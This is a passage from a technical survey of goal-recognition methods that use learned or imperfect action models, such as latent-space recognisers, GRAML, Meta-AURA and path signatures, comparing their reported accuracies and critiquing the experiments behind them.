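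For each of the three domains, a planner solved 500 navigation tasks of 100 steps each, which gave 50,000 transitions. A network with one hidden layer learned to predict the next state. Its single-step mean squared error was 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ for the particle, 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ for one vehicle and 9.6 × 10⁻⁶ for two vehicles. The researchers considered these models very high quality.

They then ran each of two recognisers with the true dynamics and with the learned dynamics. The first, called mirroring, computes an ideal path from the start to each candidate goal before the actor moves. After each observation, it computes, for each goal, the best path that passes through all the states observed so far. The likelihood of a goal is 1 / (1 + ε), where ε is the sum of the squared differences between that goal's two paths.

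The second recogniser adapts the cost-difference method. Ramírez and Geffner's markers for observed actions require editing preconditions and effects, which isn't possible inside a neural network, so this recogniser changes the costs instead. It runs the planner once with a penalty for avoiding the observed states and once with a reward for avoiding them, then compares the original costs of the two paths.

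The tests used 30 problems per domain with up to five candidate goals, and the recognisers received either 5 or 10 of the 100 states. The table gives the true-positive rate, which is how often a recogniser ranked the true goal first, with less credit for ties. Guessing at random among five goals would score 0.2.

| States seen | Time of the answer | Mirroring, true dynamics | Mirroring, learned | Cost differences, true dynamics | Cost differences, learned |
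|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | After the first observation | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| | Average over all observations | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| | After the last observation | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 10% | After the first observation | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| | Average over all observations | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| | After the last observation | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

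With 5 per cent of the states seen, using learned dynamics lowered mirroring's recognition rate at the end of the run from 0.93 to 0.67, so failures became almost five times as common. Pereira and colleagues nonetheless describe the decline as graceful. Doubling the number of observations hardly narrowed the gap. The true goal was among the top two in 83 per cent of these problems, so it often ranked second when it was not first.

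The cost-difference results don't show how learning affects recognition, because the method was close to guessing even with the true dynamics. Pereira and colleagues traced this to the planner, which improves a path gradually and stopped after 300 rounds. The two costs did not improve at the same pace, so their difference sometimes had the wrong sign. With 3,000 rounds, the method did about as well as mirroring on a few problems, but it took roughly ten times as long. Even with 300 rounds, it was slower than mirroring, at about 1,600 seconds per problem compared with 1,100.

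The learned dynamics may not be the only cause of mirroring's losses. The researchers used one implementation of the planner for the true equations and another for the neural network. The first implementation came from the software that generated the observed runs, so with true dynamics the recogniser's ideal paths may have been unusually similar to the actor's. Using one implementation for both conditions would show how much this matters. The results also combine all three domains, so it is unclear whether recognition worsened most in the domains with the largest one-step error.

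### How small errors add up

The one-step errors look too small to cause such losses. But the training measured each prediction from a correct starting state, while a planner feeds each prediction into the next one, up to 100 times. For the particle, the square root of the mean squared error is about 0.0067, which can stand for the typical error of one step. If each step adds this error e and multiplies the earlier error by 1 + g, the total after N steps is

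e · ((1 + g)^N − 1) / g

or simply e · N when g is zero. The growth rates in this table are assumptions chosen for illustration, not measurements from the experiment.

| Assumed behaviour of the errors | Total after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Random directions, so that many cancel out | 0.067 |
| Same direction, earlier error shrinks by 2% per step | 0.29 |
| Same direction, errors only add | 0.67 |
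| Same direction, earlier error grows by 2% per step | 2.1 |

The same one-step accuracy can therefore lead to final errors that differ by a factor of 30. In the navigation domains, errors can be expected to build up because a wrong velocity keeps shifting the predicted position until something corrects it. How much a final error of 0.67 matters depends on how far apart the candidate goals are.

Observations limit how much the action model's errors accumulate, because mirroring starts a new stretch of path from each observed state. With 20 steps between observations, errors that never cancel would add up to about 0.13 before the next correction. The ideal paths are not corrected this way, because the recogniser computes them from the start of the run.

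A planner can also make errors worse by searching for efficient paths. If the network wrongly predicts that some acceleration leads quickly to the goal, the planner will tend to choose it. The training runs were efficient paths produced by a planner, so the network had few examples of other behaviour that could have corrected such predictions. Pereira and colleagues left open whether training could penalise the error accumulated along a whole path instead of the error at each step.

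### Recognising goals from images

A camera supplies pictures instead of lists of facts. Amado, Pereira and colleagues (2018), in *Goal Recognition in Latent Space*, learned both the facts and the action model from pictures of puzzles. They built on Asai and Fukunaga's *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (2017), which did the same for planning. The method has four steps:

1. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, turns each picture of 42 by 42 pixels into 36 bits. Each bit serves as a fact that is either true or false, although nobody has decided what it means.
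2. A program compares the bits before and after every possible move. It groups the moves that change the same bits in the same way into one action, and makes a precondition of every bit that had the same value before all of them.
3. The autoencoder converts pictures of the start, the candidate goals and the observed states into bits.
4. An ordinary planner-based or landmark recogniser picks a goal, and the autoencoder turns it back into a picture.

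The researchers trained one autoencoder per puzzle on 20,000 pictures. The second step needs far more data because it requires every possible transition. The 8-puzzle, in which the player slides eight tiles around a three-by-three frame, has 967,680 transitions. Anyone who can produce pictures of all of them probably already has a simulator. Without the full set, the method cannot ensure that its actions apply in every state.

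The tests covered three puzzles, the 8-puzzle, Lights Out and the Towers of Hanoi, with about six recognition problems for each version. The 8-puzzle's tiles showed handwritten digits or pieces of a picture of a mandrill or spider. In Lights Out, pressing a light also switches its neighbours, and one version had distorted pictures. The table gives the accuracy of Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 recogniser in per cent, followed by the average number of goals it returned.

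| Puzzle (candidate goals) | Action model | Number of actions | 30% observed | 100% observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-puzzle (6) | Hand-written | 192 | 100 / 1.3 | 83 / 1.1 |
| | Learned, digits | 4,946 | 100 / 4.8 | 100 / 3.4 |
| | Learned, mandrill | 495 | 83 / 3.8 | 67 / 1.8 |
| | Learned, spider | 763 | 83 / 3.0 | 67 / 1.1 |
| Lights Out (6) | Hand-written | 1,392 | 100 / 5.3 | 100 / 4.8 |
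| | Learned, plain | 5,940 | 100 / 5.5 | 100 / 4.8 |
| | Learned, distorted | 12,669 | 100 / 5.0 | 100 / 5.5 |
| Hanoi (4) | Hand-written | 38 | 100 / 2.3 | 100 / 1.3 |
| | Learned | 211 | 100 / 4.0 | 100 / 4.0 |

Accuracy alone does not show most of the recognition problems that learned action models cause. With the learned model of Hanoi, the recogniser was right every time at the two levels in the table, but only because it returned all four goals. In Lights Out, however, the hand-written model left almost as many goals tied as the learned ones did, so learning was not the main cause of the ties.

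The learned models contain up to 26 times as many actions as the hand-written ones, because one real move can correspond to several patterns of bits. The three versions of the 8-puzzle have identical rules, but the digit version produced ten times as many actions as the mandrill version. Extra actions also slow the recogniser, which took about two minutes per problem with the learned model of the distorted lights, compared with six seconds with the hand-written one.

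Amado and colleagues write that, even in the worst case, accuracy with learned models stayed within 33 per cent of accuracy with hand-written ones. Their figures support this for Ramírez and Geffner's recogniser, but not for the landmark recogniser. With 70 per cent of an 8-puzzle run visible and only the top-scoring goals returned, the landmark recogniser was right every time with the hand-written model and half the time with the mandrill model. This comparison is only approximate, because the runs differed in length and there were so few problems that one failure changes the accuracy by about 17 percentage points.

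The same group tried to avoid the action model. In *LSTM-Based Goal Recognition in Latent Space*, Amado, Aires and colleagues (2018) kept the autoencoder but trained an LSTM network to output the 36 bits of the goal directly. The network was trained on between 224 and 2,520 runs per puzzle and always returned a single goal. For goals that had occurred in training, it was right in at least two thirds of the problems once 30 per cent of a run was visible, and often in all of them. For goals that had not occurred in training, it was wrong in all 150 tests, and the reconstructed goals were only about half right, little better than setting the bits at random. An action model avoids this limitation because the planner can compute a route to any state, including one that nobody has pursued.

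The action-model version also became a desktop application, which Amado, Aires and colleagues describe in *LatRec*. A person plays one of the three puzzles, and the program displays the three most likely goals after each move. Its successor, *LatRec+*, abandons the learned action model again, because, its designers say, a large number of goals were returned in learned domains.

### Models with marked gaps

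An expert who writes an action model by hand may know which parts are uncertain. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (Pereira, 2020) develops recognisers for models in which the expert can mark a precondition or effect as merely possible. For example, the expert may be sure that baking requires a closed oven door but unsure whether it requires a preheated oven.

Each mark can be right or wrong, so ten marks allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 complete models. Running a planner on each one would take far too long. Pereira instead extended landmark recognition, which needs no planner during observation. He introduced new kinds of landmarks for incomplete models and adapted the scoring to use them.

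To test this, Pereira removed information from complete models and replaced it with possible preconditions and effects. The extended recognisers were fast and more accurate than the original landmark methods at most levels of incompleteness. This kind of test favours the approach because the gaps in the model are marked, which is usually not true of a model learned from data. In the kettle example, the program treats "radio on" as just as certain as "kettle full".

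A learning program could add its own marks, for instance by treating a precondition as possible rather than certain if few recordings support it. Amado and colleagues similarly proposed giving each fact in their image-based models a degree of uncertainty, so that the program would no longer need every transition.

### Combining an action model with learned predictions

Another way to cope with a poor action model is to add knowledge of how actors usually behave. Amado, Pereira and Meneguzzi (2023), in *Robust Neuro-Symbolic Goal and Plan Recognition*, trained an LSTM network on past plans to predict the next state from the states so far. Their recogniser then tries to reconstruct the whole run once for each candidate goal:

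1. It starts from the initial state and checks whether a single action leads to the next observed state.
2. If not, something is missing. The recogniser lists every state that the action model allows next and removes those too far from the network's prediction.
3. From the rest, it picks the state with the lowest estimated distance to the next observation and the candidate goal, averaged over the two.
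4. It repeats this until it reaches the goal or has filled in too many steps in a row.

The recogniser chooses the goal whose reconstructed run contains the most observations. If goals tie, it chooses the one with the shortest run. It can skip an observation that it cannot fit into a run, which protects it from false observations.

Two domains used hand-written action models, and the other two used models derived from images. Each domain had 80 plans for training and 100 recognition problems with six candidate goals each, at observability from 10 to 100 per cent. The table shows average precision, which here also required a valid plan for the true goal. "Distance only" leaves out the network, and "network only" leaves out the distance estimates.

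| Domain | Action model | Ramírez and Geffner (2009) | Distance only | Network only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block-stacking | Hand-written | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Parcel delivery | Hand-written | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Lights Out | Learned from images | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 8-puzzle, digits | Learned from images | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

With the learned models, Ramírez and Geffner's recogniser returned about five of the six goals, so its precision was hardly better than guessing. The version without the network did much better with the same models, so they must have contained enough information to tell the goals apart. Much of the first recogniser's imprecision therefore came from how it used the models.

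The network adds a decision model by learning which of the possible next states an actor tends to choose. It predicted the complete next state correctly only 35 per cent of the time in Lights Out and 52 per cent in the 8-puzzle. This accuracy was enough because the action model limits the choice to reachable states. In parcel delivery, where the same packages can travel in many orders, adding the network slightly lowered precision.

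False observations had little effect on the combined method. When the researchers replaced 20 per cent of the observations with false ones, its precision in block-stacking fell from 0.95 to 0.91, while that of Ramírez and Geffner's recogniser fell from 0.40 to 0.07. The older recogniser has to find a plan that includes every observation, even the false ones.

The training and test plans came from the same planner, so part of the network's advantage may come from learning patterns specific to that planner. The method also assumes that a goal describes the complete final state. This suits a tile puzzle, where the goal is a full arrangement of tiles, but not a task like making soup, where the final position of the spoons doesn't matter. A domain with more facts than the network's fixed output allows would need a new network.

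### Action models written by language models

Newer methods need less hand-written knowledge or fewer recordings. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces* (2026) presents a method that learns from sequences of images. A "lifted" model has one rule for stacking any block on any other, instead of a separate action for each pair. Lifted models could avoid some of the redundancy in the models of Amado and colleagues, who named lifted actions as a goal for future work.

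Language models can also write action models. *One Demo Is All It Takes* (2025) uses one to derive a planning domain from a single demonstration, so that people no longer have to design its facts and actions in advance. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025) represents an environment at two levels and uses abstract planning actions to guide the learning of a more detailed model. The paper points out that an agent can use the same accurate model both to plan and to infer which actions led to an observation. The second use is similar to goal recognition.

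These methods were designed for planning, and success at planning is weak evidence that they would work for recognition. The kettle model with the radio produces plans that work, but a recogniser using it infers the wrong goal. In their 2024 survey, Amado and colleagues suggest that recognisers could use action models generated by language models, but warn that language models still hallucinate. The experiments by Gusmão and colleagues do not measure this risk, because their prompts contained correct, hand-written action models.

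*AutoToM* (2025) uses a language model for every part of inverse planning. The language model proposes possible values for what the observer cannot see, such as a person's beliefs or goal, and estimates the probabilities that link these to the person's actions. AutoToM combines these estimates with Bayes' rule. Unlike earlier systems of this kind, it doesn't need a fixed list of variables for each type of question. But because the same language model estimates both how the world works and how people choose, it is hard to tell which estimate caused a wrong answer.

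Wen and Amado (2025) learn cause-and-effect relations from data instead of starting from a given model, and use them to infer what would have happened under other circumstances. They report better results than earlier methods in every domain they tested, and almost no loss in noisy environments. Noise of this kind is a different problem from a wrong action model. Measuring the damage from a wrong model would require running the same recogniser and planner on both a hand-written and an automatically written model of the same domain. The comparison by Pereira and colleagues comes closest, but it used two implementations of the planner and covered only simple movement.

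## New goals, changed environments and different actors

A learned recogniser that is accurate when its training ends can be out of date a month later if the household starts cooking a new dish, moves to a different kitchen or hires another cook.

Suppose the recogniser has one policy for each of five dishes, and the cook starts making a sixth dish, curry. The recogniser still has to choose among the original five, however badly they fit. If the observed steps have a likelihood of 0.001 under the soup policy and 0.0001 under each of the other four, then with equal priors the probability of soup is 0.71.

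GRAQL, DRACO and GRAIL each need a policy for curry before they can recognise it as a new goal. GRAQL and DRACO would have to learn this policy through practice, and GRAIL, whose list of goals cannot change after training, would need recordings of curry being made. The five old policies stay valid because each describes only its own goal, whereas a classifier with one output per dish needs a new network.

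### What a new goal costs

If a hand-written action model already covers the necessary actions, an expert only has to add curry to the list of goals. Recognition is slower, however, because the planner runs while the actor is moving. In the grid tests in *General Dynamic Goal Recognition using Goal-Conditioned and Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Elhadad, Morrissey and Mirsky, 2026), Ramírez and Geffner's recogniser took about 2 seconds per problem, compared with 0.13 seconds for neural policies.

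By contrast, a bank of policies can take a long time to prepare. Shamir and Mirsky (2025) report in *GRAML* that DRACO took ten hours to prepare for five goals in a simulated car park.

A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), is a single policy that takes the goal as an extra input. If its training covers enough goals, it may handle a new one without further training. Elhadad and Mirsky (2025), in *General Dynamic Goal Recognition*, compared the two kinds of training in a maze of four rooms, where a ball must reach a target point. Both used hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed attempt as a success at reaching some point that the ball did reach.

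The shared policy, trained on random targets, needed about 2 million training steps to become nearly optimal for all of them. A policy for one fixed target needed about 300,000 steps in one run and had not converged after 2 million in another. Based on the faster run, the shared policy takes fewer training steps in total than separate policies when there are seven or more goals. This comparison covers only one fixed target and two runs, and it measures how well the policies reach targets, not how well they recognise goals.

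The 2026 paper adds recognition results for a robot arm. Its shared policy, GC-AURA, took about 1,400 iterations to train fully, compared with 400 for each of DRACO's policies, so GC-AURA needs fewer iterations in total when there are four or more goals. With four candidate goals and a tenth of each run visible, GC-AURA reached a perfect F1-score after only 600 iterations, and DRACO scored lower.

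Elhadad and colleagues also tested actors whose actions were up to 90 per cent random. The printed definition swaps the random and deliberate shares. A perfect score is hard to explain at 90 per cent, because in a run of 20 steps the recogniser would receive two actions, and both would be random 81 per cent of the time.

### Goals that arrive after training

Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues (2024), in *ODGR*, named this problem online dynamic goal recognition and divided it into three phases:

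1. In domain learning, the recogniser receives the environment's states and actions and can train before it knows any candidate goals.
2. In goal adaptation, a list of candidate goals arrives, and the recogniser prepares for it. Another list may replace it later.
3. In inference, observations arrive, and the recogniser chooses a goal from the current list.

Their first solution learned Q-functions for a few base goals on an empty grid. A hand-made rule then quickly combined them into a policy for each new goal.

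GRAML avoids comparing the actor with a policy at all. It learns a distance between runs of behaviour, so that a new goal needs only an example. Shamir and Mirsky trained it on pairs of simulated runs, each labelled by whether both runs led to the same goal. An LSTM network turns the two runs into vectors v and v′, whose similarity is

e^(−Σ |vᵢ − v′ᵢ|)

Training pushes the similarity between two runs' vectors towards 1 if the runs have the same goal and towards 0 if they don't. If the vectors differ by 0.1 in one place and 0.2 in another, their similarity is 0.74. If the differences add up to 2, the similarity is 0.14.

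To add curry as a new goal, someone makes it once while the robot records. When a cook later starts work, the recogniser cuts the recording to the length of what it has observed so far, uses a neural network to turn both runs into vectors, and computes their similarity. If there are several recordings of curry, it averages the similarities. A single recording shows only one way of making the dish, so the network must have already learned from other goals which differences between runs don't matter. In one maze, the network gave similar vectors to two runs that reached the same corner by quite different routes.

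GRAML has two versions. BG-GRAML learns from agents that each pursue one base goal, and it needs an expert or a search program to supply an example of each new goal. GC-GRAML learns from one goal-conditioned policy and uses that policy to generate the examples.

Shamir and Mirsky tested GRAML on about 200 problems in each of six environments, with three to nine candidate goals. This table gives the accuracy of GRAML, then of the method it was compared with, when the recogniser is given the beginning of a run.

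| Environment | Version | Rival | 30% seen | 70% seen | 100% seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two grids | BG-GRAML | GRAQL | 0.35 / 0.40 | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.82 / 0.90 |
| Two mazes | BG-GRAML | DRACO | 0.51 / 0.50 | 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.80 / 0.84 |
| Car park | GC-GRAML | DRACO with a shared policy | 0.43 / 0.42 | 0.76 / 0.54 | 0.89 / 0.71 |
| Robot arm | GC-GRAML | DRACO with a shared policy | 0.45 / 0.35 | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.92 / 0.95 |

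In the first two rows, the competing methods trained on the exact goals in the test, and GRAML scored at most 0.08 lower. It also adapted to new goals much faster. On the grids, a search program took an average of 75 seconds to find an example for a new goal, while GRAQL had not finished training after two hours. In the car park, GC-GRAML took 36 seconds to prepare for new goals. Shamir and Mirsky count the adaptation time as zero when an expert supplies the examples, which leaves out the expert's work.

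GRAML learns only the distance, so its designers still have to supply a simulator with rewards and choose the base goals. The choice of base goals matters because the network may not recognise goals in an area that no training run visited. In the car park, accuracy rose with the number of base goals and fell as the list of candidate goals grew.

### When the environment changes too

Elhadad and Mirsky's "general" dynamic goal recognition allows the environment to change as well as the goals. A planner-based recogniser can handle this once an expert edits the model, much as Zeng and colleagues' recogniser replanned around blocked roads. A goal-conditioned policy is trained in one environment and may be useless in another.

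Meta-AURA, the second system in the 2026 paper, uses meta-learning. It trains across a family of environments to find starting weights from which a little more training gives a good policy in any of them. It still trains a policy for each new goal, starting from these weights.

On a 9-by-9 grid, this extra training took about 100 iterations per goal, compared with 350 to train DRACO from scratch. With three candidate goals and a tenth of the run visible, Meta-AURA and DRACO both had an F1-score of 0.90, while GRAQL scored 0.64 and the planner-based recogniser 0.52. With two candidates, DRACO scored 1.00 and Meta-AURA 0.90. However, the test grid differed little from the training grids. It was empty, and they were the same size with zero to four lava tiles, so some were identical to it except for the goal.

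The maze test is more convincing because Meta-AURA trained on mazes of up to 9 by 9 squares and then had to adapt to a four-room maze of 11 by 11. With 1 per cent of the run visible, Meta-AURA scored 0.90 after 500 further iterations per goal. DRACO scored 0.40 after 1,000, which is no better than guessing between two goals. With 3 per cent visible, Meta-AURA scored 1.00 and DRACO 0.90. Each score comes from ten problems.

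Meta-AURA learns the starting weights and the policies, but people still have to supply simulators and rewards for the training environments and for each new one. All the environments must share the same states and actions. If a robot moved to a kitchen where an appliance required a new kind of action, the kitchen would not meet this condition.

### What the Gym benchmark measures

The 2025 software by Shamir and colleagues makes such systems easier to compare. It adapts six environments built on Gymnasium, a standard toolkit for simulated learning tasks, and runs GRAQL and several versions of DRACO, AURA and GRAML on them. It measures accuracy with 30, 50, 70 and 100 per cent of a run visible, with the missing steps either all at the end or scattered at random. It also records how long each of the three phases takes. The software includes no planner-based recogniser, so it cannot show whether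 learning is worthwhile when a hand-written model exists.

Its results cast doubt on the case for shared policies. The table gives percentage accuracy with the first 30 per cent of the run visible, then with the whole run visible.

| Environment | DRACO, one policy per goal | GC-AURA, shared policy | GC-GRAML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 90 / 98 | 87 / 98 | 82 / 90 |
| Car park | 100 / 95 | 53 / 53 | 54 / 85 |
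| Four-room maze | 56 / 87 | 22 / 22 | 68 / 97 |
| Maze with an obstacle | 57 / 87 | 25 / 25 | 36 / 60 |

The shared policy performs about as well as separate policies only on the robot arm, the environment in which GC-AURA's developers had tested it. In the other three environments, its accuracy is exactly the same however much of the run is visible, which suggests that its predictions hardly depend on what the actor does. DRACO with a shared policy has the same problem.

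One possible cause is that the shared policies were trained for only 1 million steps, half as many as Elhadad and Mirsky's policy needed in a four-room maze. But GC-GRAML also relies on a shared policy for its examples, and it reached 97 per cent in that maze. The problem may therefore be how the recognisers compare the policy with the observed actions. The car park results also make GRAML's earlier lead there less impressive, since DRACO with one policy per goal is far more accurate than GC-GRAML when little of the run is visible.

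### Inferring a program from a few demonstrations

All these systems choose from a list, even if the list can change. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) instead uses one to three demonstrations to infer a short Python program that describes the task, such as putting the utensils in a pot upright and in order of size. A robot can then run the program in a new scene with different utensils.

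A vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, proposes candidate programs. For each one, a planner estimates how sensible the demonstration would have been if that program described the person's task. The vision-language model then uses these scores to propose better programs.

The score extends inverse planning with two Boltzmann rules, one for the person's choice of strategy and one for how they carry it out. To apply the first rule, the planner also generates strategies the person could have used but didn't. A detour is then evidence of a subgoal only if a more direct plan would have been best without that subgoal.

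The score also favours specific programs. Suppose only 5 per cent of the efficient ways to put a mug on a coaster keep it upright throughout. One demonstration in which the mug stays upright then favours, by 20 to 1, a program that requires this over one that doesn't. Three such demonstrations raise the ratio to 8,000 to 1.

Zandonati and colleagues tested the method on 35 simulated tasks of moving shapes around a table, using demonstrations from human operators. They compared it with the same vision-language model without the planner's score, measuring how often the inferred program led to the right result in a new scene.

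| Tasks | Demonstrations | With the planner's score | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1 | 30% | 19% |
| Spatial | 3 | 59% | 22% |
| With conditions or counting | 3 | 24% | 14% |

On four longer tasks with a real robot arm, the method found the correct program for three of them after one demonstration. The planned behaviour succeeded in 42 per cent of new scenes after one demonstration and 57 per cent after three. Without the planner's score, the model never found a correct program, and its success rate after three demonstrations was 10 per cent.

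The method doesn't train a network for the task, but experts have to write a good deal of knowledge by hand: the planner's actions (picking up, moving and placing), the relations it can detect (such as one object being on another) and the format of the programs. It also needs complete demonstrations, so the tests don't show how early in a run it could recognise a goal. Because it assumes near-rational behaviour, it could treat a habit, such as walking past the park, as part of the task.

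### Matching the shapes of paths

Tesch, Gavenski and colleagues (2026), in *Online Goal Recognition using Path Signature and Dynamic Time Warping*, compare the actor's path with sample paths to each goal. A path signature turns a path of any length into a fixed list of numbers. The first level contains the total change in each coordinate. The second contains, for each pair of coordinates i and j,

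∫ (xᵢ(t) − xᵢ(0)) dxⱼ(t)

which depends on the order of the movements. Suppose a walker goes one unit east and one unit north. Both orders give the same first level, (1, 1). If the walker goes east first, the east–north term is 1 and the north–east term is 0, and if north comes first, these values are swapped.

The experiments used only these two levels. Together they record the net movement and the net area between the path and the straight line joining its ends, so a swerve to the left followed by an equal swerve to the right can have the same signature as a straight path.

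Before the actor moves, a program generates near-optimal routes to each candidate goal and stores the signatures of their successive stages in a tree. The recogniser then finds the branch closest to the observed signature. An optional step, dynamic time warping, stretches or compresses time to align the two paths, so a slow walker can match a fast one on the same route.

Tesch and colleagues tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot with seven candidate goals, using 18 maps from the game StarCraft.

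| Recogniser | Precision | Time during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Mirroring | 38.7% | about 12,000 s |
| Earlier method with stored routes | 47.9% | 0.04 s |
| Path signatures | 50.7% | 0.03 s |
| Path signatures with time warping | 53.6% | 20.5 s |

The gains over the earlier method are modest compared with the standard deviation of each score, which is about 9 percentage points. In symbolic planning domains, where states have no natural geometry, the gain was about 3 points, and time warping did not help.

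Preparation took about 330 seconds per problem without time warping, or 47 seconds per goal. Adding a goal requires only another set of routes, but changing the starting point requires building a new tree.

The method learns nothing about the actor. People supply the map, the goals and the route generator, and the researchers tuned the thresholds for simplifying the tree on ten other maps. The researchers write that the method does not rely on optimality, but the StarCraft tests cannot confirm this because the test robot minimised its travel time and the stored routes were nearly optimal. They also suggest that recorded routes could replace the generated ones. The tree would then contain the habits of whoever made the recordings.

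### From one group of people to another

A recogniser trained on one group's habits can be less accurate for another group than a recogniser that ignores habits. In the earlier example, a recogniser trained on people who nearly always walk to the grocery past the park gives the workplace a probability of 0.83 after a first step east. A newcomer who avoids the park starts nine of ten grocery trips eastwards, so the likelihood for the grocery is 0.9 instead of 0.1, while that for the workplace stays at 0.5. The correct probability of the workplace for this person is 0.5 / 1.4, or 0.36. A recogniser that assumed only efficient walking would give 0.5, which is closer than 0.83.

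The recogniser can keep a policy for each group only if the training data include both. It can then average the policies' likelihoods, weighted by the probability that the person belongs to each group. With equal weights, the probability of the workplace is 0.5. If the newcomer had already made one trip that started eastwards and ended at the grocery, the probability that they avoid the park would rise to 0.9, and the workplace would have a probability of 0.38 after the next eastward start.

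The GRAML experiments come close to testing such a transfer in simulation. Shamir and Mirsky used different learning algorithms for the agents that produced the training runs, the examples and the test runs, and added randomness to the agents' behaviour. This keeps the network from succeeding by memorising one algorithm's quirks. But all the agents learned to reach the goal under the same kind of reward, so they differ much less than people with different preferences do.

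Three of the studies described earlier show that recognisers can learn from real human behaviour, but their test runs came from the same population as their training runs. Ziebart and colleagues pooled the trips of 25 taxi drivers in one city, Duhamel and colleagues trained and tested on pedestrians in the same shopping street, and Min and colleagues studied eighth-graders playing one game. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues tested on ships absent from the training data, but they did not test goal recognition.

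A direct test would be to train a recogniser on one group, such as long-term residents of a city, and measure its accuracy on another, such as recent arrivals, with the same map and destinations. The priors would also need correcting, since the groups may differ in where they go as well as how they get there. Even within one group, actors who know they are being observed may behave differently from those in the training data.
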